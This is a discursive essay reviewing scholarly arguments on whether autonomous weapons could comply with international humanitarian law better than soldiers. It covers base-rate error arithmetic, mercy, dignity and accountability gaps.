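Trabucco and Heller conclude that machines will probably one day comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers in at least some combat situations. They fairly call their analysis "merely an impressionistic" one, because it gives good reasons to compare machines with soldiers but is not enough to predict the result.

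### Surrender, injury and taking part in the fighting

Critics of the weapons reply that the law often depends on context that sensors miss, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC, in a passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, argues that these judgements concern conduct, intent and causes, and that humans must make them in the context of a specific attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey adds that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into computer code.

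Trabucco and Heller answer that surrender is simpler than critics suppose. The law requires a clear expression of intent, such as a white flag or raised hands, and the two expect that machines will eventually recognise those signs, if they cannot already.

Their answer is reasonable for the standard gestures of surrender but harder to apply to injury. A badly wounded soldier and a sniper may both lie still beside a rifle. Arkin counted recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" that remained. Recognising who is taking part in the fighting is probably harder still, because the same movements can have different meanings. A man carrying a crate into a house may be delivering food or ammunition. A human drone operator watching the same video could make the same mistake, though he might know that the house belongs to a baker.

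Trabucco and Heller suggest restricting autonomous attacks to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. An army could let the machine attack tanks, for instance, and leave decisions about attacking people to humans. They think this would "essentially guarantee" compliance with distinction. This restriction would remove many hard judgements, but the machine would still have to recognise a tank correctly.

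### One machine in a town and in a desert

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, shows how such a weapon could fail. He imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The 99% figure doesn't measure how often the drone misidentifies buses, so a commander needs to know both figures and how many civilians or civilian vehicles the weapon will encounter.

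That last number can matter more than the machine's accuracy. Suppose a recognition program is right 99% of the time about fighters and 99% of the time about civilians. An army uses it in a town district with 10 fighters and 990 civilians. On average the program flags 9.9 of the fighters, and it also flags 1% of the civilians, which is another 9.9 people:

- fighters flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- civilians flagged: 0.01 × 990 = 9.9
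- share of flagged people who are fighters: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9.9) = 50%

Half of the people flagged are therefore civilians, although the program is 99% accurate. In a desert with 10 fighters and no civilians, the same program again flags 9.9 fighters on average, but no civilians. For civilians to make up only a tenth of those flagged in the town, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 900.

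A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly in the town, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer people to machines. It does support Schmitt's view that the lawfulness of an attack depends on where an army uses the weapon. It also makes his doubt thresholds harder to set, because a 50% chance that the target is a civilian would make any reasonable attacker hesitate. A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians but would usually miss more fighters.

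Commanders can also reduce the danger without improving a drone's ability to recognise a school bus. Trumbull suggests sending his hypothetical drone out at night, when school buses are usually empty, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools.

### What weapons in the field have added

Schmitt and Arkin wrote when there was little experience with autonomous weapons. The drone attacks that Castellanos-Jankiewicz reported near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia show that these weapons are now in use and that they kill civilians as well as fighters. Like Schmitt's two shootdowns, these attacks do not establish an error rate or show what a human pilot would have done in the same situations.

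Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials had acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. His death is relevant to decision-support systems and cannot count for or against autonomous weapons. Marijan also urges governments to be more open about how they test and evaluate military AI, which would help outsiders check claims about either kind of system.

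Average error rates would not show how often soldiers or machines make the same mistakes as one another. Two soldiers looking at the same scene may make different mistakes, and one may correct the other, whereas identical copies of a program tend to fail in the same way. If Trumbull's drone misread a certain model of bus, every copy in the fleet would probably misread it until someone changed the software. That correction could then reach the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with an army's soldiers.

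Enemies would look for such weaknesses. Disguises already fool soldiers, as Schmitt pointed out, but a disguise that works against one machine is likely to work against all its copies. Schmitt saw "one real risk" in tampering, because an enemy could take control of an autonomous weapon by cyber attack and use it against civilians.

Researchers could compare soldiers and machines directly by giving both the same scenes and information, then counting the civilians each would have attacked and the fighters each would have missed. Such a trial would be hard to make fair. Soldiers who know that nobody will kill them would probably make fewer mistakes out of fear than they would in combat, so the trial would understate the machine's advantage. It would overstate that advantage if the organisers didn't also employ people to deceive the machine.

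## Whether soldiers are the right yardstick and lawful killing is enough

Even if autonomous weapons outperformed soldiers in a fair test, some critics would still object. Some think soldiers are the wrong standard. Others object to killing by machine even when it is lawful and accurate, or fear that nobody would answer for the mistakes. Kevin Jon Heller, the international lawyer who wrote *Beyond the Ban* with Trabucco, responded to many of these critics. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenged the idea that a weapon is unacceptable because it is not human, arguing that the critics had in mind an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and never acts out of anger or fear, and that no such soldier exists.

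In 2025 the Harvard National Security Journal published two replies to the article, one by the lawyer Marta Bo and the other by Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war. It also published Heller's answer to both, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

### Comparing people with machines

Bo calls the contest between humans and machines a simplification, because armies combine the two. People label the data that train the software, decide what marks someone as a target and launch the weapon, while software increasingly shapes what people decide. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that proposes people as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male. If a strike approved this way kills the wrong man, the software misidentified him and the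 human failed to check, so it makes little sense to count his death as only a human error or only a machine error.

She also doubts that anyone has the figures for a comparison, because statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking and states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that armies know a good deal about how accurately soldiers shoot. This evidence helps, but it is not the systematic comparison that he and Trabucco found missing in 2022.

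A fair comparison would also give the human the same equipment, since better sensors do not require autonomy. Suppose a commander expects an ordinary crew to kill four bystanders, an autonomous machine to kill two, and a remote crew with the machine's sensors and recognition software to kill one. The machine does better than the ordinary crew, but under Schmitt's choice-of-means rule the commander should use the remote crew, provided that is feasible and just as likely to succeed. The legal comparison therefore covers all the commander's options, which answers part of Bo's complaint.

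Heller accepts that researchers should study humans and machines working together. He thinks a human check improves compliance only if the machine is untrustworthy, since people also wrongly overrule good advice. This is too simple, because even a reliable machine makes some mistakes that a person would catch. Someone who looked at every vehicle Trumbull's imaginary drone flagged might well notice the school bus.

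In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard the law does not set. An anti-tank weapon is not unlawful per se just because it might attack civilian construction vehicles that resemble tanks to its sensors. Even an attack near such vehicles could be lawful if it met the rules on proportionality and precautions.

Wood also applies the reasonableness standard to wounded enemies. An infantryman clearing a trench may hear a wounded enemy scream and see that he cannot fight. A helicopter crew overhead may be unable to tell, so the law requires less of the crew.

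This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine must never hit the wrong target. It also implies, uncomfortably, that an attacker who sees less has fewer duties towards the wounded. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets limits the problem, because an army may not send a poorly equipped machine when it could feasibly send a better one.

States could still choose a stricter standard than the present law. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, agreed with Schmitt that nobody should expect perfection and that the relevant comparison is with humans in the same situation. But he thought autonomous weapons should "withstand closer scrutiny than the average human soldier". People expect more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner, and more safety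 from airlines than from drivers. Heyns also pointed out that soldiers accused of wrongdoing are usually judged by fellow soldiers, who tend to sympathise with them, so a standard based on how soldiers are treated may be low.

### The charge of blind faith

Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". They complain that Heller compares real, flawed soldiers with an imagined machine. In his 2023 article, Heller cited a technology company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, as well as the figure for the weapon scanner that he and Trabucco had used as evidence a year earlier. Schwarz and Renic traced the scanner figure to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

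They also list problems that better cameras may not solve. Developers often train military systems on small, artificial or unsuitable datasets. Programs that recognise human actions struggle with bad weather and unfamiliar angles, and violent behaviour is especially hard to detect because the same act can look very different from person to person. They expect armies to use autonomy mainly for speed and volume, and point to Project Maven, an American targeting programme in which one person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

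Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows what the weapons will be able to do in ten years. He does not defend the two accuracy figures. His main answer is that his argument is conditional. He would allow an army to use an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and he would require the state that wants to use it to show that it does. He thinks machines may meet this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. He says he will join the campaign against them if they never meet it anywhere.

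He adds that the critics also rely on faith, in their case faith in soldiers. An army can put a machine through far more simulated battles than a soldier, and for the machine it doesn't have to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can do realistically. That is an advantage, but real civilians may not behave as the designers of the simulation expect.

Heller's condition is reasonable and largely answers the charge of blind faith. But in 2023 he also wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers ever would. In his later response to critics, he called it "at least possible" that machines would eventually distinguish targets better in many situations. The later wording is much closer to Schmitt's 2013 claim, and the evidence supports it better.

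### Soldiers who hold their fire

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier run along the top of a trench. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use the story to argue against autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law better than soldiers do.

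Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. A soldier may decide not to shoot, out of pity, on principle or on a whim. An autonomous weapon would remove that decision, they argue, and armies that now use only some of the force the law allows might then use all of it, against every lawful target the machines could find. They also think that people need to believe their fate is still open, and that a person targeted by a machine has no reason to believe it.

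Heyns similarly argues that, at present, an attack must be lawful and a human must also think it warranted. He has in mind cases where someone decides "It's lawful, but it's awful" and holds fire. He tells of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down.

Heller replies, as Schmitt did, that human feelings also cause atrocities. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he insists that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed compassion must also count those who showed none and deliberately killed civilians. Heller adds that soldiers who spare people they could lawfully kill can unintentionally make war less humane. For example, a machine-gunner spared out of pity may kill several people the next day.

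This reply counters the claim that soldiers' emotions make war gentler overall. It is weaker against Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the soldier's choice itself and do not claim that soldiers usually choose well. A better answer to them is that commanders can build restraint into a machine through limits like those Schmitt and Thurnher proposed, such as programming it to ignore unarmed soldiers far from the front. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine built to show restraint would weaken their case, but they see little sign that states plan to build one. Its restraint would also be decided in advance, and programmers are unlikely to anticipate cases like the man holding up his trousers.

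Most stories of mercy concern enemy soldiers, whereas Schmitt's argument concerns civilians. The two meet when a crew calls off a lawful strike because civilians would die. Suppose an army plans 100 lawful strikes, and each would kill two civilians if a crew carried it out but 1.5 on average if a machine did:

- crews call off 10 strikes: 90 × 2 = 180 deaths
- crews call off 30 strikes: 70 × 2 = 140 deaths
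- machines carry out all 100: 100 × 1.5 = 150 deaths

The machines kill fewer civilians only if the crews would have called off fewer than 25 of the strikes. Stories such as Orwell's cannot show how often crews call off strikes, but a trial that compared only completed attacks would leave out the strikes they called off.

Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders, and Human Rights Watch had this in mind when it warned of a dictator with robots. Arkin's ethical governor would help only while the people in charge left it switched on, and a dictator would find it easier to change the software than to persuade an army to fire on its own people.

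### Death by algorithm

Heyns argued that autonomous weapons should not be allowed to target people even if they could do so properly. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival, so an attacker must treat even a lawful target as an individual. Someone has to consider whether killing is necessary in each case. A programmer cannot do this because he decides in advance about people he knows nothing about. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which leaves the judge no room to consider the individual defendant. The machine cannot make this judgment either, because it does not understand the value of a life.

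He accepted that a ban on full autonomy could lead to more deaths. "Human rights are not about numbers", he wrote, and he compared the ban to the prohibition of torture, which holds even where torture might save people. He also cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court overturned a law allowing the government to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

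In a hypothetical case, a gunman is in a market with 30 bystanders. An autonomous machine would kill him and one bystander, while a soldier would kill him and three. Both attacks would be lawful and every bystander is equally at risk, so each has a 1 in 30 chance of dying if the army sends the machine and a 3 in 30 chance if it sends the soldier. Heyns's principle favours the soldier, but most of the bystanders would presumably prefer the machine. Heller doubts that it matters to a dead civilian what kind of error killed him.

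Heyns's analogies do not fit this case well. If an interrogator refuses to torture a prisoner, the bomber does any killing that follows, and if a government refuses to shoot down an airliner, the hijackers do. But an army that refuses to use the machine in the market kills three bystanders itself. Heyns could reply that the army should call off the attack, but that would be a reason not to attack with soldiers either.

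Heller also answers that human killing is often just as impersonal. According to Schwarz and Renic, his examples include the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Neither death seems more dignified than being killed by an autonomous drone. Paul Scharre goes further and says that soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death, a claim that The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes and disputes.

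Schwarz and Renic respond that a soldier who fires blindly into a wood still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. Heyns admitted that people under attack today can rarely appeal to the attacker's humanity, but thought it mattered that they could still hope to. Both replies are somewhat persuasive when a soldier can see the person he is shooting at. When a missile kills someone from far away, the difference is almost entirely in the attacker's mind, and that seems a weak reason to let two more people die.

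Heyns also limited his objection to weapons without "meaningful human control". He described a weapon that enters a building to find one commander and spares the civilians whom a bomb would kill. He thought its use could be acceptable if a human had chosen the target and the weapon struck soon after launch in a confined space. He even suggested that armies might have a duty to use such weapons. Heyns and Schmitt might well have agreed to send the machine after the gunman in the market if an officer had picked him out.

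### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch asked in *Losing Humanity* who could be held responsible for a killing by a fully autonomous weapon. In 2015 it argued in more detail that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability, and that a court cannot try a machine in their place. Punishing people for unlawful killings is meant to deter others, so using a weapon whose killings nobody can be punished for could weaken the protection of civilians.

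Schmitt replied in his first 2013 article that the objection rested on a "false premise", because a human need not control a particular attack to be responsible for it. His examples cover the first two cases below but not the others.

| What happens | Who could be criminally liable |
|---|---|
| A programmer sets the machine to attack civilians | The programmer, and a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing |
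| An operator sends a machine that cannot tell fighters from residents into a town | The operator, and a commander who ordered the attack |
| An operator knows that the machine sometimes mistakes buses for tanks and takes the risk | Uncertain, because it depends on the degree of intent a court requires |
| An operator has good reason to trust a well-tested machine, and it makes an error nobody could have foreseen | Probably nobody |

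Schmitt's reply therefore deals well with people who knowingly misuse the weapons, but it covers reckless users only if courts accept that taking a known risk is enough for guilt. Bo notes that war crimes of this kind have required direct intent, though she expects the law to move towards punishing people who knowingly take such risks or fail to supervise the weapons.

The state may be responsible for unforeseeable errors even if no individual is. Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, argues that the state is always responsible, through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. State responsibility could give victims' families a claim to compensation, but it would not punish anyone.

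Heller answers that honest human mistakes go unpunished too. Bo quotes his example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, and who commits no war crime if he is wrong. For Heller, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians and courts can punish someone for three of the deaths. Machines in the same battles wrongly kill four, and courts can punish nobody. Unpunished deaths fall from seven to four, but the share that goes unpunished rises from 70% to 100%. Heller's test favours the machines if the number of deaths matters most, but someone who thinks every wrongful death should at least be open to punishment will find them worse.

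Bo denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She argues that armies often use the word "mistake" to hide failures spread across an organisation, where the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible for the dead. Talbert and Wolfendale similarly argue that few, if any, civilian deaths from American drone strikes are the kind of honest mistake that excuses those involved. If they are right, Heller is comparing machines with a standard that is already too lenient.

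Autonomous weapons would add programmers, data labellers and testers to the people who can blame one another. Bo warns that courts might respond by blaming whoever was nearest, as investigators of some air accidents blamed pilots for failures of automated systems that the pilots barely controlled. She proposes changing the law of responsibility to cover everyone who had some control. That would be sensible whether or not states ban the weapons, because decision-support systems raise the same problem.

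### If machines did harm fewer civilians

Heller distinguishes critics who doubt that machines will ever do better than soldiers from those who refuse to compare the two. Good evidence that a machine harmed fewer civilians would resolve the first group's doubts, at least for that machine in that setting. It would not resolve the point about equipment unless it came from a trial that included soldiers with the same sensors.

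Any such evidence would leave the dignity objection intact, because Heyns had already assumed that the machines might save lives. It would weaken but not defeat the objection from mercy, because Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh it. The responsibility problem would also remain, though it would involve fewer wrongful deaths, and lawmakers could reduce it without banning the weapons.

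Heyns feared that people who left the killing to machines would have less reason to prevent wars. This worry applies even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths. A machine that halved the civilian deaths in each war would not reduce the total if it also led to twice as many wars, and comparing soldiers with machines in battle could not reveal that effect.
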